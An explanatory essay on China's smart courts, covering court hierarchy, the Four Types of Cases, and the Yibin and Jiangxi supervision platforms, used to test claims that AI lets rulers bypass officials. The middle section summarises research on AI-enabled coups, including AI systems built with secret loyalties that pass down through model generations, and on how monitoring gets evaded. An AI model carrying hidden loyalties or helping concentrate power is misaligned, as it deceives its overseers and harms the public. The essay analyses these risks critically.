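# What China's smart courts show about whether AI lets central government bypass its officials

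## How China's judges are organized and supervised

Smart courts are Chinese courts that work through digital platforms with varying amounts of artificial intelligence (AI) built in. China began building them in the mid-2010s, and since 2024 some have also used large language models, AI systems that can read, summarize and write documents. Smart courts offer a way to check the claim that advanced AI will let a central government rule without relying on the judgment and loyalty of its officials, because Chinese judges are themselves officials. *The Judicial System of China* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the courts' caseload at around 45 million cases a year. According to He, the courts are primarily a tool for carrying out the policies of the government and the Chinese Communist Party ("the Party"), and settling disputes comes second.

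### The court hierarchy

China has four levels of courts. Primary courts sit in counties and urban districts, intermediate courts in prefectures (roughly a large city and its surroundings), high courts in the provinces, and the Supreme People's Court in Beijing. Under the National People's Congress' *Organic Law of People's Courts of the People's Republic of China* (2018), each higher court oversees the work of the courts below it. The Supreme People's Court hears appeals from the high courts and reviews death sentences, but much of its power comes from writing rules. It interprets statutes, publishes guiding cases for lower courts to follow, and issues reform plans and management rules to about 3,500 courts.

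Besides overturning judgments on appeal, a superior court in China can impose policies on a lower court, give guidance on pending cases, take cases away, influence appointments, and inspect and grade the lower court's performance, according to *Order of Power in China's Courts* (Li, 2023). Judges also ask for direction themselves. *The Case-Instructing System in Chinese Courts* (China Justice Observer, 2018) describes how a judge who is unsure how to rule asks the appeal court and follows its reply. The losing party's right of appeal then means little, because the court that would hear the appeal has already answered the question.

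Within each court, a single judge hears the simpler cases and a panel of three or more hears the rest. The court's president, vice presidents and division chiefs supervise the judges and answer for them politically. Every court also has an adjudication committee, made up of the president, vice presidents and senior judges, that takes up major, difficult or complicated cases. The panel must carry out the committee's decision. According to China Justice Observer, the committee could previously settle the facts in such cases, but since the recent reforms it may discuss only how the law applies. Most committee members also hold leading posts in the court's Party organization, which is why Dui Hua, a human rights group, calls the committees a principal channel for Party influence on cases.

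### Local governments, the Party and "the centre"

The local legislature elects the president of its court, and the legislature's standing committee appoints the other judges at the president's request. Li points out that a court ranks one level below the government of the same territory, and that its president has no seat on the local Party standing committee, the small group that runs the territory. In the 2000s the local police chief often headed the political-legal committee, the Party body that coordinates police, prosecutors and courts, while the court president was an ordinary member.

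*The Limits of Judicial Reforms* (Ye 2023) describes how a political-legal committee intervened in an ordinary rent dispute. A customs office in a rich coastal city sued a company that had stopped paying rent on a building it ran as a hotel. The company threatened to have its employees petition higher authorities and protest. The committee, worried about its record on social stability, called meetings with the court and the customs office, and the customs office agreed to let the company stay at a lower rent. The company defaulted again. The customs office sued again, won, and applied for an eviction, but more than half a year later the hotel was still open.

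In 2014 the central leadership tried to cut such ties by moving control of lower courts' staff and budgets up to the provinces. Ye interviewed some 50 judges, prosecutors and Party cadres between 2017 and 2019 and concluded that the attempt largely failed. Provincial budgets covered basic salaries, but not enough clerks or the local bonuses that made up a third to a half of a state employee's income in the richer cities. Courts went back to local governments for the difference, to which they were no longer entitled. Central authorities also ordered digitalization projects, paid part of the cost and expected local institutions to find the rest. *"Detaching" Courts from Local Politics?* (Wang 2020) also found that the reform had limited results and that local authorities kept considerable influence over appointments and money.

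The reform looks better when judged by verdicts. *Assessing the Economic Impact of Judicial Centralization in China*, a brief from Stanford University's research center SCCEI, summarizes work by Ernest Liu and three co-authors on 133 million cases from 2014 to 2021. After a court came under provincial control, local defendants' win rate against outside plaintiffs fell by 3.3 percentage points, or 7.3% of the earlier rate. It fell by 15.8% for firms with ties to the local government, but did not fall for firms with ties to the provincial or central government.

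These results are compatible with Ye's. Ye studied where courts' money came from in four southeastern cities, while Liu and his co-authors counted who won cases across the country. A court can keep asking the mayor for bonuses while ruling for the mayor's favorite firms somewhat less often. But the better-connected firms were unaffected, which suggests that part of the influence moved up a level of government.

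"The centre" therefore includes more than one actor. The Party leadership wants courts that people trust, but it also wants to be able to intervene when it sees a threat to stability. The Supreme People's Court has made consistent judgments a priority, but it depends on Party and government bodies that it does not command. Provincial high courts have to put central policy into practice while other provincial departments control the funds and posts. "We have to practically beg them every day," one high court official told Ye. The officials asked for stricter and more detailed central rules rather than more power over those departments, which they thought unrealistic. Court presidents have local careers and local bills to pay. One reportedly volunteered his staff to persuade residents to leave a street that the government wanted to redevelop, and the staff received a bonus of two months' salary.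 A tool that helps a provincial high court see what its judges are doing doesn't necessarily help Beijing see it.

### The courts' double task

Courts in China apply the law to ordinary disputes, and they also serve political aims, above all social stability, when a case affects them. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, stresses that the great majority of cases are routine, and that a single judge generally tries them and makes the final decision. The two roles conflict because political control requires someone who can pressure judges in important cases, and the law is predictable only if judges are free from such pressure. In a recent slogan, the Supreme People's Court tells courts both to take a political view and to handle matters according to the rule of law. The Supreme People's Court Monitor, a blog on the Chinese courts, guesses that front-line judges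 learn such phrases at Party meetings and then return to their cases.

Papagianneas describes this arrangement using two terms that the lawyer Ernst Fraenkel coined for Nazi Germany: a "normative state" that follows rules in conventional matters, and a "prerogative state" that can suspend them whenever it sees its interests at stake. Li disputes this division, arguing that the relative rank of the parties and the judges affects outcomes in every field of law, whether or not anyone considers the case sensitive. The hotel dispute gives Li some support, because a lease doesn't look political until the tenant threatens a protest. If Li is right, a system that picks out sensitive cases will detect only some of the political influence on Chinese court rulings.

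### From sign-off to lifelong responsibility

For a long time superiors handled the double task by signing off on judgments before they took effect. A front-line judge drafted a decision and sent it to the division chief, who passed it to a vice president or the president of the court if the stakes were high enough. Harder cases went to a meeting of the division and sometimes on to the adjudication committee. This gave leaders wide discretion, meaning room to choose between outcomes that the rules allow, which they could use out of sight. Papagianneas links the system to widespread corruption and to a lack of accountability, because the person who decided a case often hadn't heard it.

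The judicial responsibility reform of 2014–2015 largely ended sign-off by removing court leaders' power to review and sign judgments in cases they had not heard. Judges became responsible for life for the quality of their cases, and liable if they deliberately broke the law or if their gross negligence led to a wrong judgment with serious consequences. New "professional judges' meetings" offered advice that a judge could decline. Court staff had to record any attempt to influence a case, whether it came from inside or outside the court. A review system introduced in 2023 has brought back some of the sign-off.

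The Supreme People's Court reported in its white paper *Judicial Reform of Chinese Courts (2013-2018)* (2019) that single judges and panels now decided over 98% of cases directly. This self-reported figure counts who formally made the decision, which is easier to establish than who influenced it. But Chinese field research that Papagianneas reviewed also found a real gain in judges' autonomy. He attributes part of this gain to Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, whose consolidation of power, independently of any software, gave local institutions a reason to carry out central orders.

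After the reform, judges became more resistant to leaders' suggestions because they would carry the blame for their decisions for life. Leaders were still responsible for the political correctness of their subordinates' work, but a record of intervening could ruin a leader's career, and they feared that ordinary supervision would count as interference. Many became unwilling to supervise at all, but worried that similar cases were getting different results and that they were losing control of sensitive ones.

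Other court leaders kept intervening informally. Some researchers whom Papagianneas cites found that leaders in the courts they surveyed avoided registering their interventions, lawful or not. They could do so because they still had a large say in judges' careers, and because a record might trigger an investigation that would hurt everyone involved, including the judge who made the record. The official databases therefore understate interference by an unknown amount.

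### The Four Types of Cases

The Supreme People's Court's answer was to spell out when leaders must step in. Its 2015 rules on judicial responsibility named four categories of sensitive or difficult case, known as the Four Types of Cases, in which leaders could require a judge to report on progress. A leader who disagreed with the judge had to take the matter to a professional judges' meeting or the adjudication committee, and could no longer give private instructions. The categories were vague, so local courts wrote their own versions. Shenzhen's intermediate court, for instance, issued checklists in 2019 to reassure its leaders that they were acting within their authority. National rules followed in November 2021. Finder and Papagianneas (2022), in *Guidance on the Special Handling of Four Types of Cases & Its Implications*, set out both versions, matched here by subject:

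| 2015 rules | 2021 rules |
|---|---|
| Group disputes that may affect social stability | Mass disputes, or cases of wide public concern, that may affect social stability |
| Difficult and complex cases with a significant impact on society | Major, difficult, complex or sensitive cases |
| Cases that may conflict with a judgment of the same or a higher court | Cases that may conflict with judgments or rulings of the same or a higher court in similar cases, either from the past three years or still pending |
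| Cases in which someone reports that the judge has broken the law | Essentially unchanged |

The largest expansion is in the second row, where a case no longer needs a social impact to qualify. The drafters had in mind cases such as a complicated and sensitive divorce that has little effect on anyone else. In principle, a case in any area of law could now fit. A further article lets leaders apply the same supervision to cases outside the four categories, including disputes over very large sums and cases in which the court plans to impose a death sentence or acquit the defendant. A plan to impose an ordinary prison sentence does not by itself draw this attention.

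Once someone has flagged a case, a panel must hear it, and a leader may preside or change the panel's members. Leaders may also read the file, attend the hearing, ask the panel to reconsider, or refer the case to the adjudication committee or a higher court, but they may not rewrite the decision themselves. They must record what they do in the case file and on the court's digital platform, where the parties' lawyers cannot see the record. Under the 2021 rules, such measures do not count as interference, which was the reassurance leaders had wanted. Judges can be penalized for concealing that a case belongs to the Four Types, and leaders can be penalized if their intentional or grossly negligent failure to supervise leads to serious errors.

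Papagianneas points out that the rules do not explicitly ban oral instructions, formerly the main way of influencing a case, and that they allow supervision wherever it is "otherwise necessary". The Supreme People's Court complained that under the 2015 version some courts had neglected supervision, some had applied the categories too broadly, and others had effectively brought back the old approval system. Supervision also depends on someone noticing that a case is sensitive, so the 2021 rules call on courts to use software that flags such cases automatically.

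### What a smart court is

Papagianneas (2024), in *Smart courts, smart justice*, uses "smart court" as an umbrella term because no standard model exists. It covers any court, physical or online, that conducts cases on a digital platform with tools that automate particular tasks. The Supreme People's Court has pushed the program since 2016, and most of what it has built is digitization, including scanned files, online filing, video hearings and databases. This matters for AI because no AI tool can read a case file that exists only on paper. The court's 2019 white paper lists over 28,000 courtrooms equipped for recording and remote trials, and a national database that updates every five minutes and takes in 70,000 to 80,000 cases a day. Speech recognition, which transcribes hearings, was among the more advanced items. According to The China Story's *Smart Courts*, an explainer that predates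 the language models, judges still make the decisions, and programs that can decide cases without a human remain limited.

Outsiders know much more about what these systems are supposed to do than about how judges use them. Papagianneas had planned to study how judges use them, but the pandemic and a worsening climate for foreign researchers cut off his access. In 2022 he got a short questionnaire to a few judges, and one replied. Others declined because their superiors had refused permission. His work therefore relies on official documents, as does much of the other research.

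Software can bypass officials to three degrees. Monitoring reveals what they do, for example through a platform that shows a court president when each judge took each step in a case. Steering changes what they decide, perhaps by showing a judge similar judgments or warning that a draft departs from them. Replacing them means that an outcome takes effect without a judge choosing it.

Long before they had computers, Chinese courts monitored and steered judges by having division chiefs and court presidents sign off on their decisions. These officials had interests of their own. If software sends its reports to the same officials, the central leadership still depends on them. Even if software replaced judges, someone would still have to choose which cases it decides and what rules it applies.

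## The argument that AI could free rulers from depending on officials

The argument that AI could free rulers from their officials comes mostly from people who study the risks of advanced AI. They wrote with soldiers and civil servants in mind more than judges. It has four steps:

1. Rulers need officials for information about what is happening, for judgment where the rules leave a choice, and for carrying out decisions.
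2. Officials can therefore refuse an order, delay it, or distort what they report.
3. AI can do a growing share of this work, and can watch the people who still do the rest.
4. The check that officials place on rulers therefore weakens.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most dramatic version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organization Forethought. They argue that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this dependence spreads power through society. They point to the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, in which two senior US officials left their posts rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and to soldiers who refused to join coups. A leader who replaced such people with AI systems loyal only to him would not face that obstacle. In one of their scenarios, a popular president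 deploys AI across the executive branch, makes it prioritize his directives, and keeps only minimal checks on legality. They don't expect AI to be this obedient by default, but they think a leader who pushed hard enough might well get his way, especially in a crisis.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could reduce states' dependence on people without a coup. In its account, states serve human interests largely because humans staff them. Even a totalitarian state needs people to run its security apparatus, and officials everywhere use their own discretion in applying the law. Competition between states, lower costs and the wish for control would push governments to hand this work to AI gradually, possibly including judicial decisions. AI systems would appeal to rulers because, "if successfully controlled", they don't build power bases of their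 own, take bribes or object on principle. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and his co-authors mainly fear that a small group of people will end up in charge, while Kulveit and colleagues also fear that the bureaucracy will depend so heavily on AI that even politicians lose control of it. So even if judges lost power to software, Beijing would not necessarily gain it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. Others have restated the argument about rulers' dependence on officials with little change. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the American AI company Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, observes that people seizing power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that advanced AI could make this cooperation unnecessary.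 Anthropic's remedy is for Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" needed and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. But a government that trains its own AI can leave these refusals out. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Hadshar, describes a quieter outcome in which elections, law and the threat of strikes still formally exist but no longer constrain anyone, because large projects no longer need people.

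Officials' resistance is milder in courts than in coups, since a judge is more likely to tilt a ruling or delay a case than to refuse an order outright. This check on the central government is not always worth keeping. A judge who favors the mayor's firms is also obstructing Beijing, and outside plaintiffs did better when the 2014 reform weakened that kind of obstruction. The smart courts can help show whether the central government is becoming less dependent on officials, but not whether that change is regrettable.

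### When an official complies

Getting someone to act as you wish, when you cannot see all they do and their interests differ from yours, is known as the principal–agent problem. The superior is the principal and the official is the agent. In the simplest model, disobeying brings the official a gain *g*, which might be a favor from the mayor or the satisfaction of a judgment he thinks right. With probability *p*, a superior detects the disobedience and imposes a penalty *F*. The official complies when the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain:

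*p* × *F* ≥ *g*

In an invented example, an official gains 10 by disobeying and loses 100 if caught. If superiors detect 5% of deviations, his expected penalty is 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is less than the gain, so he disobeys. If a digital platform raises detection to 20%, the expected penalty rises to 20 and he complies. The threshold is a detection rate of 10%, the gain divided by the penalty. Fairly simple monitoring could therefore matter a lot, because the platform can miss four deviations in five and still change his behavior.

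If the official hides three quarters of his deviations from the record, perhaps by giving instructions over the phone instead of on the platform, the software can check only the remaining quarter. It catches 20% of those, or 5% of all his deviations, so the expected penalty falls back to 5 and he disobeys again. The software's statistics would not reveal the problem, because it still catches 20% of the deviations that reach it. To restore compliance, superiors would have to catch 40% of the recorded deviations or double the penalty to 200. They could also make hiding harder. If hiding takes effort and risk worth 5 to the official, his net gain drops to 5 and the existing penalty is just enough.

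Detection also deters misconduct only if superiors are willing to punish it. In the case without concealment, a superior who acts on half of what he sees cuts the expected penalty from 20 to 10, which is barely enough to deter, and one who acts on a quarter cuts it to 5, which is too little. Chinese court leaders, as described earlier, have reasons not to punish what they see.

False alarms weaken deterrence too. Suppose superiors, relying on the software, also punish 15% of officials who did nothing wrong. An official now faces an expected penalty of 15 if he obeys and 20 if he disobeys. Obeying saves him only 5, which is less than the 10 he gains by disobeying.

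Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that false alarms are unavoidable. Any predictive system needs a threshold for raising an alert. Lowering it catches more real cases but also flags more innocent people. The trade-off is worst when real cases are rare. In their example, software that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It flags nearly all ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people.

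Improper judgments are presumably more common than dissidents, so a tool that looks for improper judgments would be wrong in a smaller share of its alerts, but that share could still be large. If 50 judgments in 1,000 were improper and a tool classified 90% of both kinds correctly, it would flag 45 improper judgments and 95 proper ones, so about two thirds of its alerts would be wrong. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can change this. That seems too strong, because at 99.999% accuracy the false alarms in their own example would fall to about ten.

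The bigger weakness of the compliance model, when applied to judges, is the assumption that superiors know what an obedient judge would do in each case. Rulers depend on officials' judgment partly because they can't say in advance what they would want. Software can measure how far a draft judgment departs from earlier ones, but the usual outcome is sometimes wrong, and leaders who fear a protest may want an exception themselves. If superiors penalize every departure, judges will stop making good exceptions as well as corrupt ones.

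### Loyal officials and competent ones

A ruler can also avoid disobedience by choosing people who are unlikely to disobey, but he then has to accept less competent people. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why in "Dictators and Their Viziers", which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls the first model of this trade-off in autocracies. In a simplified version of the model, a plotter invites the ruler's close adviser, the vizier, to join a plot. Only a competent vizier can tell whether the plot will succeed.

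In this example, whose numbers are also invented, three plots in ten would succeed, and a vizier gains 10 by joining a successful plot and loses 10 by joining a failed one. A vizier who can't tell the plots apart can expect to lose 4 by joining, since 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, so he stays loyal. A competent vizier joins only the three that will succeed. A ruler who feels insecure is therefore safer with mediocre advisers, and accepts worse decisions. The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a column by one of the model's two authors, calls it a "toy model", useful for illustrating events but often impractical for precise forecasts.

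*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a later model in which the problem is self-reinforcing. Repression lowers the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what he stands to lose if he falls. He then values loyalty even more relative to competence, makes worse decisions, and ends up in an information bubble.

AI seems to offer a way out, because it might combine a minister's ability with no ambitions. This holds only if the ruler can control it. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the Forethought report, argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power will have to trust it and can't easily use humans to control it at the same time. The competent vizier was dangerous because he knew when the ruler was weak. A capable AI adviser would also have this information, and its operators might too.

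The model applies only loosely to Chinese judges, because they can't overthrow a ruler. But a judge who knows the law well and trusts her own reading of it is both more useful in a hard case and harder to direct. Software that helped an obedient but mediocre judge write sound judgments would ease this trade-off between competence and obedience without replacing any judges. That seems more realistic for a court than the fully automated state in the scenarios above, and it would still reduce the central government's need for independent-minded people.

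### Bad feedback and new dependence

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue nearly the opposite of the power-concentration case. They think AI can weaken autocracies by confirming what their rulers already believe. Software can be biased under any government, but in a democracy the people it harms can protest and seek redress, which gives the error some chance of being noticed. Autocracies have fewer such channels, so the leaders who would have to correct the bias may not see it.

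A court could get into such a loop without anyone intending it. Suppose a city's judges have long favored local firms. Software trained on their judgments would present a win for the local firm as the normal result. Judges who followed it would add more such judgments to the database, and the next version would be trained on those. The city's judgments would become more consistent every year, and officials in Beijing who looked only at consistency would mistake the court for an exemplary one.

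Some evidence for this kind of failure comes from an experiment using data on censorship in China, described in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression beforehand, because people who fear punishment change what they write, which makes the data less informative. Accuracy dropped further during crises, when people revealed what they really thought, and more data did not easily fix the problem. The experiment concerned what citizens write, so it applies to courts only by analogy. The counterpart would be court leaders who keep their interventions off the record.

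Officials can also falsify the data. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local authorities to suppress alerts when Beijing demands stability and to inflate threats when it demands vigilance. Firms that sell the software may exaggerate its reliability. One of their cases involves the health codes on people's phones that determined who could travel during the pandemic. China introduced the codes to control disease, but in 2022 local officials in Henan province reportedly turned rural bank depositors' codes red to keep them from traveling to a protest that would have embarrassed the officials.

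Carrying out decisions is a separate problem. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but that they still rely on people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. In the hotel dispute described earlier, the customs office won its case but still had not got the tenant out. Software that produced a better or faster judgment would not have removed the tenant.

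Even where AI takes over officials' work, rulers may come to depend on whoever builds and runs it. Researchers at Forethought worry about AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve an institution while covertly serving someone else. A company's chief executive could have its AI workforce build the next generation of AI to be loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on until systems loyal to him were running in the government and the army.

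Ordinary court software also creates this problem. Someone has to choose which past cases it learns from, decide how unusual a draft must be to trigger a warning, and fix it when it breaks. Court leaders can assess a judge's work, but many of them probably can't assess an engineer's. On the other hand, a few dozen engineers are easier to watch than tens of thousands of judges, and a government can buy from several suppliers so that no single one has too much leverage, as the Forethought report recommends for military AI. The ruler would still depend on this smaller group, and each person in it would be harder to replace.

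### What would count as evidence in the courts

No court uses the kind of AI that Forethought's scenarios assume, which outperforms top human experts and can control robots. But evidence from courts can show whether software that monitors, steers or replaces officials has the effects that the argument depends on in each case. The number of courts that have installed a system is weak evidence of these effects, because judges can log in every day and still decide cases as before. The useful evidence is what officials did differently and who was able to take advantage of those changes.

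| Degree | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Higher courts learn of delays or interventions that local leaders had not reported, and act on them. Judges and leaders then behave differently even where hiding is possible. | Leaders move their instructions off the platform. Staff enter false or incomplete data. Reports go no further than the court president, or superiors ignore them. |
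| Steering | Judges change outcomes after a warning or a list of similar cases, in the direction that central rules require, including in cases that matter to local leaders. | Judges ignore the warnings or word their drafts to avoid them. Outcomes converge on an old local pattern. Local courts choose the settings. |
| Replacing | Outcomes take effect in disputed cases without a judge choosing them, under rules that the centre sets and local officials can't easily override. | Software handles only paperwork and drafting. Judges rewrite the parts that matter. A supplier or a local court controls how the system decides. |

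An observation in the middle column would still not prove that the software was responsible, because the judicial responsibility reform and Xi Jinping's consolidation of power happened at around the same time as the platforms were introduced. The most convincing test would compare courts that received a system early with similar courts that received it later.

Replacement is the easiest of the three to misread, because a judge's signature on a judgment doesn't show that the judge decided the case. A judge who signs every machine-written draft without reading it is no longer deciding cases, regardless of who is formally responsible for them. Better evidence is how often judges change the drafts, and whether they change the result or only the wording.

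## The Yibin and Jiangxi platforms that track sensitive cases

Two of the best-documented monitoring systems in Chinese courts come from Yibin, a city in Sichuan province, and the high court of Jiangxi province. The judicial responsibility reform had led judges to resist supervision in the name of independence and made their leaders afraid to supervise them, and both courts wanted to fix this. Papagianneas reconstructed the two systems from court officials' reports in the 2020 and 2021 editions of an annual survey of court technology, and from local rules and press releases.

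### From a flag to a frozen case in Yibin

Yibin's intermediate court wrote its rules before it built the software. In 2017 it let court leaders approve procedural steps, but left disagreements about substance to the collective bodies that the national rules already prescribed. It also banned oral instructions, which it called a hidden form of the old sign-off. In 2018 it defined the Four Types of Cases, which leaders must supervise, more concretely. These cases included labor disputes with many litigants, cases involving criminal gangs, and lawsuits in which one party was a government department of the same rank as the court.

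The court then turned these descriptions into checklists for criminal, civil and administrative cases and built a decision tree from them. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a result. Suppose, to invent a case, that 60 dismissed workers sue a factory for unpaid wages. The software extracts the details from the filing and checks, for instance, whether this is a labor dispute and whether the number of plaintiffs is above some limit. If so, the case goes through these steps:

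1. The platform flags the case to a court leader, gives the reason, and uses colors to show how far supervision has progressed.
2. The leader either declines to supervise the case, with a reason, or picks a measure from a fixed list, such as asking the judge for a report. If the leader does nothing, the platform records that too.
3. If the case meets the court's own criteria for higher sensitivity, the platform also warns the court one level up. That court can leave the matter with the lower court, or take over supervision and send guidance through the platform.
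4. Throughout the case, the platform logs each step the judge takes. If it detects a breach of procedure, such as a missed deadline, it can freeze the case until the judge has reported to a leader and the leader has released it.

The judge, a court leader, or staff in the offices that register cases and manage trials can also start supervision manually at any stage with one click. A judge might do this to share the blame with a superior for a decision she would otherwise answer for alone. The designers anticipated this and let leaders reject requests about cases that don't qualify.

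The technology is simple. Papagianneas compares the court's rules to a chain of if-then statements, and this rigid structure made them easy to automate. Most of the work was deciding beforehand which cases were sensitive and what a leader could do about them. The software can only use what is in the file, so someone would probably have had to manually flag the hotel lease dispute described earlier.

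Freezing a case goes beyond monitoring because the court's president must then approve its continuation, according to *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* (Papagianneas, 2021). This gives court leaders back some of the control over cases that they lost when the reform ended their sign-off, though it doesn't dictate an outcome. A judge who has missed a deadline and needs her case released is in a weak position to refuse advice on how to decide it.

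### Appeals, delays and "integrity risks" in Jiangxi

Jiangxi's high court installed its platform in every court in the province. The court admitted in its report that staff had been picking out sensitive cases ad hoc, and that leaders had learned of some too late. The platform screens each new case, compares it with others in the database, and produces a risk assessment. It sends suspected Four Types cases straight to a court leader, who must choose a measure. Papagianneas attributes the screening to AI but gives no figures for how many sensitive cases it misses.

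When an intermediate court overturns a county judge's ruling or sends the case back, the platform also lists the differences between the two rulings and prompts the county judge to reply. She can agree or object, and the appeal judge can then defend the decision. If they still disagree, the case goes to a review committee of the high court. The platform can pick eligible committee members from a database, and it keeps their opinions permanently. The high court can therefore see how its appeal judges justify their decisions, as well as how county judges decide cases.

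The platform also gathers every overdue case in the province into one database and starts supervision automatically. Chinese law generally gives a court six months to finish an ordinary civil case. The court's president can allow six more, and anything longer needs a higher court's approval.

Another function checks 41 "integrity risk" points in a case and sends a warning when it finds a procedural error at one of them. Because it looks for procedural errors, a judge who took a bribe but followed every procedure might not trigger a warning. The platform fills routine gaps in the case data automatically and reminds judges daily about those it can't fill. Higher courts can use the data from all these functions to evaluate judges and court leaders.

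Jiangxi's courts have a separate tool called the "judge e-assistant", which sorts scanned files and drafts documents. Its designers presented it as relief for overworked judges and explicitly contrasted it with systems built for supervision. But it also records the decision at each procedural step, and managers can use these records. Papagianneas concluded in 2021 that the Yibin platform and the e-assistant both increased supervision and left less room for discretion, despite nearly opposite intentions.

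### Who sets the sensitivity

Both platforms keep records on supervisors as well as judges. A leader could once stay out of an awkward case by saying he hadn't known about it, but Yibin's platform now records that it alerted him and what he did next. Finder and Papagianneas write that supervising such cases also counts in leaders' performance evaluations under the 2021 national rules. Leaders often prefer to leave no record, but once a case is flagged, both acting and doing nothing leave one, so a leader who wants to avoid a record has to prevent the flag.

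The Yibin design may let him do so, because each court decides in advance which cases its system reports upward as sensitive. In the invented wage dispute, a court that set the limit at 50 plaintiffs would alert the court above it, but a court that set it at 100 would not. In the compliance model from the previous section, the official would help choose the probability that his superiors catch him.

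There are good reasons to let courts adjust the settings, and the drafters of the 2021 rules deliberately left room for local conditions. Officials in Xinjiang may take a workplace disturbance seriously, while in Guangdong protests over late wages are frequent and attract little notice, according to Xin He's *Pressures on Chinese Judges under Xi* (2021). A single national limit would send either too many alerts to Guangdong's higher courts or too few to Xinjiang's. But the same freedom suits a court president who doesn't want his superiors to look into a case involving the mayor. Nothing in Papagianneas's account indicates that higher courts check the settings.

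Warnings go to the next court up, not to Beijing. An alert from a district court in Yibin reaches the city's intermediate court, and one from the intermediate court would reach the high court of Sichuan. Papagianneas suggests that lower courts want to take charge of sensitive cases early and handle them well enough that a higher court never needs to change the result. If so, a well-run local court would send little information upward.

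Jiangxi's platform concentrates more information at the provincial level. Some of it rests on facts that a county court can't easily redefine, such as the date a case began, but courts can still manipulate dates. According to Xin He, many Chinese judges have asked litigants to withdraw their cases before the annual statistics were due and promised to accept the cases again afterward.

The central government contributed by ordering courts to record every step and by promoting successful local systems as models. It benefits mostly indirectly, through provinces that learn more about their courts but may not pass the information on. Local systems, often built with private firms, may not be compatible with one another, which makes it harder for Beijing to compare them. Permanent records could still help the central government, because an inspection team arriving years later could find out which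 alerts a court president ignored, if the system sent them.

### The "digital iron cage"

A Supreme People's Court development plan for 2019–2023 described the goal as an "iron cage" around the judicial process. Papagianneas uses the phrase "digital iron cage" for platforms that judges and leaders can't work outside of. These users can take only the actions on the menus, and the platform ties each action to a particular person. He compares this to Israel, where researchers found that a fully digital court system steered judges along set paths.

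In Papagianneas's reading, the cage lets the Party-state intervene in cases without giving up ordinary legal procedure. Leaders in principle have no reason to get involved in a case unless it is flagged. Once it is, a leader has to respond, but with a limited set of measures and on the record, which makes it harder to pass off a personal favor as a defense of social stability. People still make the decisions, but the software limits when and how. In his later dissertation, Papagianneas adds that goals that look contradictory from outside don't seem so within the Chinese system, because its elites believe technology can turn the administration of justice into a science.

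This is convincing as an account of what the designers wanted, but Papagianneas says his sources can't show whether the platforms work this way. Both reports describe model cases, which officials publish to guide other courts, so he was studying systems that the judiciary already considered successful. He argues that the reports are fairly reliable because court officials wrote them for other officials. That seems reasonable for the list of functions, which another court might want to copy, but less so for the results, since a court seeking recognition has little reason to report that its leaders still phone their judges. Courts in Beijing, Hebei, Zhejiang and elsewhere have built similar platforms, which shows that the idea was popular but is little evidence of its effects.

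The problems that do appear in Jiangxi's report are more informative because they are unflattering. Some local courts had not organized their work around the platform, and awareness and use of it were low. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the platform is a cage nobody can avoid. First-instance judges were reluctant to object when an appeal court overturned them, and appeal judges were unhappy when lower judges did object, which they regarded as "talking back".

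Reversals count against a lower court in its evaluations, so its judges have a motive to object. But an objection leaves a lasting record that they disagreed with the superior court that will hear the next appeal. Many judges probably choose not to object. A high court that relied on these exchanges would then mistake their silence for agreement, especially in cases decided by the appeal judges they fear most.

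Courts are still pursuing the general approach despite these problems. *On Digital Courts* (Jia 2024) describes the internal purpose of the newer "digital courts" as continuous quality checks and risk warnings. Shanghai began building one in 2023, starting with small tools that alert supervisors to flaws in cases. The city's high court wants the second phase to include AI tools that also help judges handle their cases. Its procurement requirements cite a February 2025 Party opinion that called for more work on digital courts.

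### Pressure that leaves no record

The best evidence on whether recording changes behavior comes from interviews, and it concerns the general duty to record interference rather than these two platforms. Xin He, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, interviewed 17 judges and three former judges from different regions and levels of court. They had rarely heard of anyone recording a leader's improper interference. Even a record of legitimate involvement could cause alarm. When one judge mistakenly recorded a government official's part in a case related to social stability, local leaders and officials at the higher court had to make great efforts to delete the entry. A platform that stores everything permanently should make such deletions harder, but it also gives people more reason to keep things off it.

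Xin He distinguishes influence that the Party considers legitimate, such as instructions on a case that could cause unrest, from influence for private ends. Officials may well record the legitimate kind on the platforms, since the 2021 rules protect leaders who follow the procedure. Someone seeking a favor for a relative gets no such protection and has good reason to keep the request off the platforms.

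Such favors have become rarer and more cautious. Leaders used to send judges written notes telling them to take a case seriously and follow the law, which signaled an interest in the outcome. Since the reforms, these notes have almost vanished. In one of Xin He's cases, the president of an intermediate court had a relative who was being sued for back wages. The president phoned a vice president of the court below, who called the judge to his office, showed her his notes of the call, and asked her to see what she could do without getting into trouble. She cut the award from 10,000 to 5,000 yuan, which was within her discretion. Xin He writes that before the reforms, she would have dismissed the claim.

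Yibin's platform would probably have missed this because the case was small, its result was unremarkable, and the conversation took place in an office. Even if the platform had sent a warning to the next court up, that court's president was the one who had asked for the favor.

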